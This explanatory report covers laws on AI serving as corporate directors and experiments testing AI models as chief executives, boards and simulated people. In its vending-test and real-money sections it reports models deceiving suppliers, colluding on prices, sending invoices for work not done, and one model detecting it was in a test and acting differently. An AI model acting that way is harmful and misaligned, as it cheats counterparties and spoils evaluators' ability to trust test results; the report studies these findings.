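In *Development of Management Systems Using Artificial Intelligence Systems and Machine Learning Methods*, a dissertation on AI for boards of directors, Romanova (2025) found no country that regulates by law how autonomous AI may operate in corporate governance, and described existing systems as working practically in a legal vacuum. "Legal vacuum" is an exaggeration, because the rules on directors exclude AI, and Kazakhstan's financial regulator has objected on legal grounds to the AI director at Samruk-Kazyna. Still, few laws deal with an AI that runs a firm without holding a post.

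Some American legislators want explicit bans. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* (2025) would bar an AI from serving as an officer, director or manager, or in a similar role, in any corporation, partnership or other legal entity, and would void any such appointment. This would cover the officers that Delaware's natural-person rule leaves out and the managers of LLCs. Owners or users would be responsible for harm that an AI caused, and the AI itself could not be held liable. According to Fox News, the bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, argues that the law must draw a clear line between person and program as AI systems act more like humans.

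The bill would also declare every AI system nonsentient for all purposes under state law. It defines AI as any system capable of simulating "humanlike cognitive functions", such as learning or problem solving. An AI could therefore meet the 2021 theory's condition by fully simulating human mental states and still be barred from office in Ohio.

The bill appears to have stalled. The record for the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* (2025) shows that a House committee heard testimony three times in October and November 2025, including opposition from TechNet, a technology industry group. The record showed no vote by June 2026, and unpassed bills lapse when the two-year session ends on 31 December. The Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* (2025) proposed almost the same ban, and another Missouri House bill repeated it in 2026. Idaho and Utah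 have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, but those laws don't cover positions in companies.

Ohio's ban would not stop a human officer from following an AI's advice on every decision. Another clause in the bill might do more, because it would require owners to maintain "proper oversight and control measures" over any AI whose recommendations could reasonably be expected to affect human welfare, property or public safety. Failure to supervise could count as negligence. An AI that recommends closing a factory fits that description even if it holds no office. But the bill doesn't define proper oversight, so courts would have to decide whether reading a summary and signing it was enough.

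### European duties to oversee AI

The European Union already has detailed oversight rules in its AI Act, although the most relevant ones don't apply yet. Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a system's provider must supply it in a form that enables the people overseeing it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

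- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it safely to a halt.

The overseer must be able to do these things but doesn't have to approve each decision, so a human on the loop is usually enough. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces on camera, two competent people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

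The rule on automation bias may be difficult to enforce, because a regulator can more easily check whether a provider included a warning than whether the overseer kept it in mind. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 paper, also argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

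Annex III covers eight areas, including education, employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, and essential services such as credit (INNOQ, *Annex III*). Company strategy is not one of them, so choosing which rival to buy, how much to borrow or which country to enter would not make an AI high-risk.

An AI executive would come under the Act when it managed individual people. According to the European Commission's *Employment*, for example, a system that assigns a law firm's cases based on each lawyer's past behaviour is high-risk, but one that matches staff with free desks is not. Tools that rank job candidates are also high-risk, which would seem to include those that rank human candidates for chief executive. A board could therefore face stricter rules for an AI that helped it choose a chief executive than for one that set the company's strategy.

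Closing a factory is harder to classify because the Commission's examples mostly concern systems that evaluate individual people. A closure ends hundreds of jobs, but an AI could recommend one based on sales and energy prices without assessing any workers.

A system's real influence does affect whether it counts as high-risk under the Act. In another of the Commission's examples, humans formally oversee drivers' pay at a ride-hailing platform, but in practice an algorithm sets it and appeals rarely change anything. The Commission treats the system as high-risk despite the formal oversight. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, the test for employment is whether the AI materially influences the decision, even if a human manager remains formally responsible.

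Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A firm can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In most cases it must also let the person contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

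According to guidance from European regulators, a decision can be "solely" automated even if someone signs it. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result, and a token gesture doesn't count. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By that reasoning, an AI can be the decision-maker in law even if a bank employee formally approves or rejects the loan.

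The Platform Work Directive is stricter but covers fewer firms, namely digital platforms that organise people's work, such as food-delivery apps. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Platforms must employ enough competent people to oversee their automated systems, and must review the systems' effects on workers at least every two years. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The Commission's page on employment describes a tutoring platform that automatically suspends tutors whose ratings stay below four out of five for three weeks, and the directive appears to forbid such suspensions.

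The AI Act, the GDPR and the directive protect job applicants, borrowers and couriers from decisions an AI makes about them, but they do not cover a board's strategic decisions. A shareholder who thinks an AI is running the company badly has to rely on ordinary company law, which lets her vote against the directors or try to sue them.

### How long the rules might last

Legislatures can change any of these rules. The law professor Stephen Bainbridge explains in an article for the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2017) that Britain did not restrict companies from serving as directors before the 2006 Act. He opposes rules that limit boards to natural persons, because he and Todd Henderson want companies to be able to hire a specialist firm as their board. If a legislature allowed this, the firm could have an AI do the work, and its clients might prefer that. The ban that Parliament passed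 in 2015 would let ministers make exceptions by regulation, with Parliament's approval, provided that every company kept one human director.

Competition between jurisdictions could add to the pressure to allow AI directors. Delaware gets a large part of its state budget from company fees and taxes, so if another state allowed AI directors and companies began to move there, Delaware would have a strong reason to follow.

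On the other hand, companies have little reason to fight a natural-person rule. A firm that earns $1 billion a year can comply by paying a handful of directors perhaps $300,000 each. Requiring people to study and approve the AI's decisions would add far more in salaries and slow the company down, so firms would have more reason to lobby against it. The rules that do least to protect real human authority may therefore last longest. A company whose AI made every decision could satisfy Delaware's law on directors indefinitely if its human directors read the AI's reports, agreed with them, and could persuade a court, if challenged, that they had understood what they were approving.

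## Controlled tests of AI as chief executive or board

A board that follows its AI on every decision will do well only if the AI is good at running a company. Since 2024, researchers have tested this by having AI models run simulated companies, take part in a board meeting and, most recently, handle small amounts of real money.

### A simulated car maker

The first large test ran from February to July 2024. In it, 344 people and OpenAI's GPT-4o played a game in which they made a chief executive's decisions for a car maker, as Hamza Mudassir, Kamal Munir and colleagues describe in *Can Gen AI Really Outperform Human CEOs* (2024). The human players were students at universities in Central and South Asia and senior executives at a South Asian bank. heise online's *AI as boss* quotes a description of the game as a "coarse-grained digital twin" of the American car industry, meaning a simplified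 mathematical model. The game used real data on past prices, car sales and economic trends, including the Covid-19 disruption, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024).

GPT-4o beat the human players on profit and market share. It did worse in "black swan" events, rare shocks that nobody plans for, such as a pandemic. Business Insider reports that the game's virtual board fired GPT-4o sooner than the humans for this reason. Whether GPT-4o was the better chief executive therefore depends on how well the owners could bear losing the company.

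Mudassir and colleagues concluded that AI can't take on a chief executive's full responsibility. Cambridge Judge Business School quotes their view that AI leaves human leaders free for "strategic judgment, empathy, and ethical decision-making". But the results they report cover profit, market share and survival in the job, so they don't show whether humans or AI are better at empathy or ethics. The human players were students and bankers, so the game didn't compare GPT-4o with anyone who had run a car company. Mudassir founded the firm that designed the game, and the article suggests that AI could replace some of strategy consultants' work, so he may have a commercial interest in the result.

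### A software company run for 500 days

The most detailed test is *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), from Princeton University, which had sixteen AI models run NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. NovaMind starts with $1 million in cash and no customers. A model's score is the company's cash after 500 simulated days, and the simulation ends early if cash falls below zero.

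Each simulated week, the model can take any number of actions, using 34 tools. It can set prices, buy advertising, fund research, add server capacity, pay for customer support, negotiate with business customers and post on a simulated social network. It does this by writing code, and it can search a database with 19 tables of sales, cancellations, complaints and other records.

The company earns money from subscriptions and in-product adverts, and spends it on servers, computing, support, development, market research and advertising. The model usually has to spend first and may wait weeks to find out whether the spending worked.

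The customers belong to 26 groups, some of which the model can discover only by paying for research. Each customer has a secret maximum price and expects higher quality at higher prices. For example, a customer might accept a quality score of 40 at $20 a month but require 70 at $45. If she rates the product 60, she subscribes at $20 but not at $45. The model has to infer these thresholds using only data on who subscribes, who cancels and who complains.

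Most decisions have side effects. More adverts bring in money but make the product worse to use. Tighter usage limits cut computing costs but annoy customers, which damages the company's reputation and so slows the arrival of new customers. A competitor also keeps raising what customers expect. Part of each rise is 20% to 50% of NovaMind's own total improvement, so after a 10-point improvement, that part would be 2 to 5 points. The competitor is slower to copy improvements aimed at one group of customers than improvements for everyone.

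Only three models finished above $1 million in their best runs, and none beat a simple program that used no AI. The table shows eight of the seventeen results.

| Player | Bankruptcies in three runs | Cash after best run | Average days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | Not reported | $15,756,408 | 500 (best run) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | $12,630,078 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | $11,313,982 | 294 |
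| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | $2,399,209 | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 | $365,346 | 500 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | $75,126 | 500 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | $33,260 | 401 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | Bankrupt | 36 |

Across all sixteen models, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Even in their best runs, thirteen of the models did worse than leaving the million in the bank.

### How the models failed

Some models went bankrupt within weeks by overspending, while others survived by doing very little. Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly chose to cut spending, wait and protect its cash, and its best run ended with about $71,000. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million at one point in its best run but then lost nearly all of it.

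The weaker models were bad at finding out what they needed to know. Each group of customers responds best to one type of advertising, and Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 spent less on the best type than the 20% that random guessing would have put there. They were also much worse than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at forecasting their own cash four weeks ahead. Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on improvements for particular groups of customers, compared with 11% for Grok 4.20.

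A good score didn't always mean the company was well run. GPT-5.6 Sol grew quickly, then let its customers go until it had none by day 420. Opus 4.8 also lost all its customers partway through. Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers until the last week, but on day 469 it forecast that weekly spending on operations would fall from $35,000 to $7,000 by the end. Winding a company down this way is sensible when only the final cash counts. The owners of a real company would also want it to have customers on day 501, and they would probably dismiss an executive who left it with none, even with $11 million in the bank.

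### What the simple program's win means

The winning program keeps its prices fixed, concentrates on a few groups of customers and adjusts server capacity to recent use. It had an advantage over the AI models because Chen and colleagues found its settings by trying many combinations in the simulator and keeping the best, whereas each AI run started with no experience of NovaMind. The program's win shows that a simple strategy can succeed, but not that anyone could have picked that strategy on day one.

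The program also falls far short of the $2.2 billion that Chen and colleagues roughly estimate an ideal player could finish with. Fable 5's best run reached about 0.6% of that amount.

The results include no human players, so they show how AI models compare with one another but not with humans. This is the test's biggest gap for anyone who wants to know whether AI could replace a chief executive. A capable founder might finish with $100 million or go bankrupt in the first year, as many real founders do.

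The scores also depend on the test's set-up. The test software wiped each model's working history at the start of every simulated week, leaving only its instructions and its own notes, so a model that took poor notes would do badly even if its business judgment was good. When Chen and colleagues instead ran Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools made by Anthropic and OpenAI, both models took fewer steps per day and earned less. Every run also used the same random seed, the number that determines a simulation's chance events, so a successful strategy might work only in this version of the market.

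The ranking has already changed once. The project's June web page, *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), lists GPT-5.5 among the three models that finished above $1 million, but in the revised paper GPT-5.5's best run ended with $33,260. According to the June page, one Fable 5 run stopped because the model refused a request. In its other two runs, Opus 4.8 sometimes responded in its place after refusals, so Fable 5's June score partly reflects Opus 4.8's work.

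In a shorter version lasting 50 days, no model finished with more than it started with. Chen and colleagues think this shows that the models can't coordinate their decisions even towards a short-term goal. It could also mean that a company with no customers needs more than 50 days to earn back what it spends on finding them.

### Conflicting advice from four executives

A chief executive seldom works from a database alone. The finance chief wants to save money that the technology chief wants to spend, and each knows things the other doesn't. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a different test, also named CEO-Bench, built around this problem.

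In this test, the AI runs a company and decides how much money to move between its divisions. It considers advice from the chiefs of finance, technology, operations and marketing, who each have private information. A scoring program then checks whether the plan deals with the advisers' disagreements, moves an amount that suits the company's situation, takes account of earlier decisions, and obeys rules such as limits on how much a division can lose.

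Five models each attempted 13 scenarios once. Google's Gemma-4-27B scored highest overall, at 73.9 out of 100, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-9B scored lowest, at 63.9. All five were best at obeying the rules, with scores from 79 to 93, and worst at judging how bold to be, with scores from 58 to 70. Dai and colleagues found that models sometimes followed one adviser and ignored the rest, became cautious whenever the situation was unclear, or forgot their earlier decisions.

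An AI chief executive's habit of following one adviser affects who controls the firm. If the AI always sided with the human finance chief, the finance chief would have real authority despite the AI's formal authority. Appointing the AI would then have moved power from one human to another.

Dai and colleagues also report that models that engage more deeply with conflicting advice tend to act less decisively, a problem human committees often share. The average scores only weakly support this trade-off. GPT-OSS-20B scored three points higher than Gemma at integrating advice and two points lower on boldness, which fits the claim. But across all five models, those that scored higher at integrating advice also tended to score higher on boldness. The reported trade-off may be compatible with this pattern, because the boldness score measures whether a shift is the right size rather than how large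 it is.

With one attempt per scenario, differences of two or three points could easily be luck. Some larger differences also look odd. For example, Nemotron scored 86 on the scenarios with the most conflict and 59 on the easy ones. Dai and colleagues suggest that extreme conflicts may give clearer signals, but with 13 scenarios across four difficulty levels, each level has only about three, so one lucky answer could change its average a lot.

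The models were also small or old. None was close to the strongest available in 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best AI can do. A single model played all four advisers and the chief executive in one pass, which made the test easier than a real executive meeting because no adviser could argue back, hide a weak forecast or complain to the board afterwards. The scoring program compares each plan with strategies that the researchers had judged acceptable, so a high score means that the AI agreed with the researchers and doesn't show that the company would have made money.

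### An AI board against six human ones

*Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* (Yakubovich, Shekshnia and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could do a board's job. The researchers, from the business schools INSEAD and Wharton, gave the same business case and agenda to six boards of human executives and one board of AI agents.

*Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026) describes a test in which each board held a two-hour meeting, which the researchers transcribed. Independent human experts and AI assessors then judged the boards on eight criteria, including the quality of the decision, the use of facts, the fairness of the process and the performance of the chair. The AI board did better in almost every way. Assessors wrote that the humans "hesitated and circled around options without landing on a clear strategy", hadn't engaged much with the documents and seldom turned their strategy into concrete targets.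 The AI board cited figures from the documents, resolved discrepancies between them and ended with clear decisions and next steps.

This is useful evidence about preparation. Many directors are part-time and don't read everything they receive, while an AI board reads all of it. But the criteria mostly concern how well a board discussed a case, and nobody could check whether its decision would have worked. Some complaints about the humans, such as "difficult to follow", could apply to a transcript of almost any good conversation. AI agents compose their contributions as text, so these read like finished prose.

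The AI assessors may also have been biased. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models can recognise their own writing and tend to rate it more highly. The human experts also preferred the AI board, so this possible bias can't be the whole explanation, but it makes the AI assessors' agreement weaker evidence. A test of one AI board on one case also can't show how often an AI board would make a serious mistake.

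Assessors did find a weakness in what they called the "informal, interpersonal and cultural aspects of governance". INSEAD's summary of *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* mentions building trust and empathy in particular. The researchers conclude that AI boards won't replace human ones but can help them rehearse a discussion and find what they have missed.

That weakness could be serious, because in Ferreira and Li's model a board can help only if the chief executive is willing to bring it her hard problems. The boards in the experiment were given their problem, but a real board often has to get a worried executive to admit that there is one.

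### Vending machines

The longest-running tests use a much smaller business. In *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), AI models ran a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in what Petersson calls "meltdown" loops, in which they went off topic and rarely recovered.

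Andon Labs, the firm behind the test, replaced it with the harder *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model has $500 and one simulated year. Suppliers may overcharge or deliver something other than what they promised, deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000, roughly four times as much.

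The best models are improving quickly. GPT-6 Astra finished with 61% more than GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest model in the Princeton test. If it improved on GPT-5.6 Sol's best run there by the same proportion, it would finish with about $18 million and beat the simple program. That is a guess, because NovaMind is a harder business to run, but the program's lead may be out of date. Newer models aren't always better, though. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, about $1,900 less than Claude Opus 5.

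All three models in that test deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented past prices to get better ones and misled suppliers about agreed terms. GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428, kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in an earlier competition between models, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. Agreeing on prices with competitors is a crime in many countries, and executives have gone to prison for it.

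The model behaves this way partly because it is told that only its final bank balance counts. A human manager given the same instructions would still have to worry about lawsuits and reputation, but a cheated supplier in the simulation can't sue. Chen and colleagues add that because an AI plays the suppliers in Vending-Bench, a model can gain from promises that no real supplier would believe. Some of the profit may therefore come from simulated suppliers being easy to fool.

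A model may also behave differently if it detects that the business isn't real. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised that it was in a test and recalled details of the published paper. It suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps. It also placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts, and it finished twelfth. Its suspicions were partly right, since the test does include dishonest suppliers. But its score may be a poor guide to how it would run a real shop, such as the one Anthropic had Claude manage.

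### Tests with real money

Tests with real customers avoid some of these problems. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, released in December 2026, three of the newest models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Each business had a bank account, a website and a way to take payments. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all fifteen lost money, a total of $2,742 before the cost of running the models.

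GPT-6.2 Astra came first with the smallest average loss, $89 per business. It spent little on advertising and sold nothing, and it turned away customers because it interpreted a 24-hour delivery rule too strictly. Claude Fable 5.2 made eleven of the twelve sales, including funeral programmes and energy reports for builders, but spent so much on advertising that it lost an average of $203 per business. Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost $256 per business.

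As in the Princeton test, doing almost nothing was a good way to protect the score. An owner looking for a chief executive might prefer Fable 5.2, which at least found paying customers. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its adverts bought something, against roughly 4% for a typical business run by humans. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought about 26 sales, and at the same average price its five businesses would have come close to covering their losses. The trial also lasted only 77 hours, in which few human founders would make a profit, and it included no human founders for comparison.

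### Executive tasks the tests leave out

Together, these tests cover pricing, advertising, purchasing, budgets, product investment, simple negotiation and the discussion of a business case. In the Princeton test, the customers are formulas, so a model can do well without simulating a human mind, which is the 2021 theory's condition.

That condition might matter most in managing people, which has had little testing. NovaMind has budgets for support and development but no staff who can resign. In *YC-Bench*, another simulated start-up, the AI manages employees. SuanNi reports in *How Top AI Models Survived a Year‑Long Virtual Startup Simulation* that the company began with $200,000 and eight employees, and that three of twelve models made a profit. But assigning work to simulated employees is much easier than dismissing a real one. A manager who dismisses someone has to explain the decision,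 may face a lawsuit, and has to keep the person's colleagues from leaving too.

No test included owners who disagreed with one another or changed their minds. Chen and colleagues left out fundraising, legal compliance and security to keep the simulation affordable. A real chief executive whose company was running out of money would go to investors, admit what had gone wrong and try to persuade them to wait. That negotiation can decide whether a company survives, but the models whose companies went bankrupt had no way to attempt it.

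People also chose the goal in every test. The models decided how to make money, but nobody asked them whether the company should accept lower profits to keep a factory open. Under Ru's distinction between carrying out work and steering it, people still did the most important part of the steering. Even a perfect score would show only that AI can pursue an owner's goal without help.

None of the models had to answer for failure. Grok 4.20 bankrupted NovaMind three times and began each new run with another $1 million. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a September 2026 test with real money, in which Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for $12,431 for work it hadn't done, and people at Bottleneck Labs had to cancel the invoices.

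## Experiments on how well AI can simulate a particular person or human choices in general

The 2021 theory's condition is that AI can simulate human minds, which the business tests didn't measure. Other researchers have tested this more directly by comparing an AI's answers with those of real people.

### The Wade test

The experiment closest to a chief executive's work took place at Zapier, a software company with more than 700 employees. *The Wade Test* (Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand, 2024) examined whether staff could tell their chief executive, Wade Foster, from an AI. The researchers trained a chatbot, the "Wade Bot", on Foster's Slack messages, emails and public statements, according to Harvard Business Review's *Why CEOs Should Think Twice Before Using AI to Write Messages* (2025). They then collected questions from 105 employees, had Foster and the bot answer them, and asked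 employees which answers came from the bot.

Employees correctly identified the AI's answers 59% of the time, while guessing would give about 50%. They would get the same result if they recognised the AI in 18% of cases and guessed in the rest. Staff who had been at Zapier for three years or more did only slightly better than newer staff, scoring 62% compared with 58%.

Employees also rated an answer as less helpful if they believed the AI had written it, even when Foster had. But the poor quality of an answer may have caused the belief, because people may assume that a poor answer came from a machine. To test this, a second study had 218 Americans read real and AI-generated answers in the style of company earnings calls. They rated answers labelled as AI lower, whether or not AI had written them.

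The test measured whether the bot sounded like Foster, not whether its answers matched his views. Foster told Harvard Business Review that he never read an answer and thought it wasn't him, and that some were better than he could have written. But with others he thought, "I kind of disagree". He could trace those answers to things he had written, but the bot had lost the context, and he suspected other people wouldn't have noticed. An employee who acted on such an answer would have followed a policy that wasn't Foster's.

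### Simulating a thousand interviewed people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared a language model's answers with those of the real people it was simulating. An AI first interviewed 1,052 American adults aloud for about two hours each. The participants then completed the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on subjects such as politics, religion and family, took a personality test, and played economic games for real money. The researchers gave the model each person's interview transcript and told it to answer as that person.

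People don't always answer the same question the same way, so participants retook everything except the interview two weeks later. They repeated 79.5% of their survey answers. Park and colleagues divided each simulation's accuracy by the participant's consistency. For example, if someone repeats 80 of 100 answers and her simulation matches 70 of the originals, the simulation scores 70/80, or 87.5%.

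The first version of the paper reported a score of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of personalities, stresses that this is not the raw rate of agreement, and notes that it covers only recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks, not whether the simulation could pass for the person in conversation. In 2026 Park and colleagues revised their paper, adding simulations that combined the interviews with survey answers and comparing the original model, GPT-4o, with a much newer one.

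| What the model knew about the person | GPT-4o, answers matched | Claude Opus 5.5, answers matched | Opus 5.5, scaled by people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 56.2% | 60.4% | 77% |
| Interview | 65.6% | 69.4% | 88% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% | 92% |

The scaled scores are high partly because many survey answers are easy to guess. Always guessing the most common answer would match 59.3% of them, or 75% after scaling. The best simulation in the table closes about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and how consistently people repeat their own answers.

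A scaled score can also exceed 100%. Suppose a woman gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time. If she is asked twice, her two answers will match only 82% of the time, but a simulation that always gave her usual answer would be right 90% of the time.

The interviews didn't help the model predict how much money participants would share with other players or entrust to them in the games. Simulations that used interviews and surveys predicted these choices no better than demographic simulations did, or than assuming that everyone made the average choice. Their predictions were too close to the choice that would earn the most, and so were the newer model's. This failure is more worrying in a copy of an executive than a wrong guess about religion, because executives' decisions often commit money and depend on other people's cooperation.

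Three members of the team, including Park, later founded Simile, which develops AI simulations of people. They had designed the study and collected the data before then.

### Digital twins

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that has detailed information about one person and answers in their place. Olivier Toubia and colleagues published the largest public data set for building digital twins, *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which contains more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues, including Toubia, invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies. They asked the twins the same questions and compared their answers with the people's on 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular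 job.

The correlation between people's answers and those of their digital twins averaged only 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Peng and colleagues also measured accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's on the response scale. The twins, which were given hundreds of personal answers, scored 74.8%, 1.4 percentage points above the 73.4% scored by a model given no information about the person. A model given only demographics scored 74.6%, and random answers scored 62.9%.

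These results are compatible with Park and colleagues' much better ones, partly because the two teams calculated correlations differently. Suppose Ann and Ben each rate each of four proposals out of ten. Ann gives them 9, 7, 4 and 2, and Ben gives them 8, 8, 3 and 3. A simulation that answers 8, 7, 4 and 3 for both is never more than one point off, and its ratings rise and fall with theirs. It does very well by Park and colleagues' method, which compares answers across questions for each person. Peng and colleagues compared answers across people for each question, and the simulation fails that test because it gives the first proposal the same rating for both, though Ann likes it more than Ben does.

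The questions also differed. The interviews in Park's study contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave the model a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Peng's studies put people in situations that their earlier answers revealed little about. Even a conventional statistical model given up to 650 other participants' answers to the question it was predicting stayed below a correlation of 0.29. So the twins probably did poorly in large part because 500 answers reveal little about what someone will do in a new situation. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that people's own inconsistency also limits how well any twin can do, and Peng's figure of 0.20 isn't adjusted for this.

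Better information about a person seems to help. In Park and colleagues' 2026 revision, simulations that used interviews and surveys matched the person 73% of the time, while a generic simulation matched 64% of the time. But Peng and colleagues found that the answers of their digital twins, which are simulations of particular people, were closer to the generic model's answers than to the real person's. Using a stronger model may matter less than having better information, because Peng and colleagues tried several others, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall than GPT-4.1.

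An executive copy would face conditions closer to those in Peng's studies than in Park's. A firm would need a copy of its chief executive for new decisions, especially those where she would choose differently from other executives, more than for learning her views on religion. Such differences tended to shrink in the twins, whose answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

The twins' answers were more favorable to algorithmic hiring than those of the people they copied. A twin of a chief executive who distrusts AI might therefore let AI make decisions that the executive would have kept for herself. However, twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, which most executives have. Peng and colleagues suggest that twins may be more useful as well-informed advisers than as exact copies.

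### A model of human choices in general

In *Centaur* (2024), Binz, Akata and colleagues tried to simulate people in general by training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 further on a collection of psychology experiments. The data covers more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments, on subjects from risk-taking to moral dilemmas, according to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted people's choices better than existing psychological models in 159 of the 160 experiments. The version published in *Nature*, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), adds that the training made the model's internal activity more similar to human brain activity.

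Critics replied that predicting choices is different from reproducing the process behind them. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanisms of thought and could probably model almost any data with regular patterns, whether or not a mind produced them. On this view, Centaur models behaviour without cognition, much like Searle's Chinese Room, except that critics can point to errors in Centaur's output.

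*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found such an error in a simple learning task. One option paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after a while the two swapped. People notice the swap and change their choice several rounds later. Centaur predicted each next choice well when it could see the choices so far, but it behaved differently from people when it played by itself. Predicting is easier because people often repeat their last choice, so a model can score well by predicting a repeat. An AI executive would have no earlier human choices to base its predictions on.

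Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argue that Centaur's fundamental limitation is in understanding instructions. A model that had learned the usual answers to a familiar type of problem could do well without understanding the question, but would go wrong when the question changed. For example, if the owners of a fast-growing company told their AI to stop expanding and pay dividends, it might keep expanding.

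Results from 2026 are mixed. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) reports that recent versions of Centaur generate behaviour that is often difficult to distinguish from that of humans. But *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) found that the way current AI agents go about a task still reliably distinguishes them from people, even when their scores are the same. Peng and colleagues also built digital twins on Centaur, which was trained on how people in general choose, and these were worse at imitating individuals than the twins built on GPT.

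### Whether an executive needs a human-like mind

If AI agents can match people's results on a task by a different process, the task doesn't require a human-like mind. The simple program that won the Princeton business test is a cruder example, because it didn't simulate anyone's thinking.

Executives mostly need to anticipate how groups of customers or staff will react, and current models are moderately good at predicting groups. Park and colleagues repeated five published psychology experiments with both the participants and their simulations. The best-informed simulations were mostly right about which effects were larger, with a correlation of 0.92, but typically made the effects look about five times too large relative to the spread of people's answers. An AI executive with this fault might choose the right advertisement and then spend far too much on it. In Peng's studies, the twins'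 average answer to a question was about as accurate as the average from ten real people, and many firms could survey ten customers in an afternoon.

Predicting one particular person matters more in a negotiation, such as with a founder who may or may not sell. Digital twins are weakest at this, though none of these studies measured how well human executives do it. An AI could also make an offer without predicting the founder's response and see what the founder says.

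Full mind simulation doesn't look necessary for running a firm, and it isn't sufficient either. Most people couldn't run a car maker, so an AI that perfectly simulated one of them couldn't either. The AI would have to simulate a capable executive, and would then be only as good as that executive.

### What a faithful copy would inherit

A faithful copy of an executive would repeat the original's mistakes, such as bad acquisitions, and could make them in several subsidiaries at once. Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate found in 2008 that overconfident chief executives were more likely to buy other companies, and that investors reacted worse to their deals. They identified overconfidence partly by whether executives held share options long after it made sense to cash them in.

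The best copy of an executive and the best decision-maker can be different systems. Suppose an executive gets 70% of yes-or-no decisions right. A copy that matches her 90% of the time, with random mismatches, gets 66% right. An AI that gets 80% right, with errors independent of hers, agrees with her only 62% of the time. An owner who wanted good decisions would choose the second AI, although it is a much worse simulation by the standards of the digital-twin studies.

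Today's digital twins already differ from the people they simulate. They used facts that the real people didn't know, and they didn't show some common human biases in newly designed tests. Peng and colleagues count this "hyper-rationality" as a distortion, but a firm might count it as an improvement. Centaur, by contrast, was trained to predict what people chose, including their errors.

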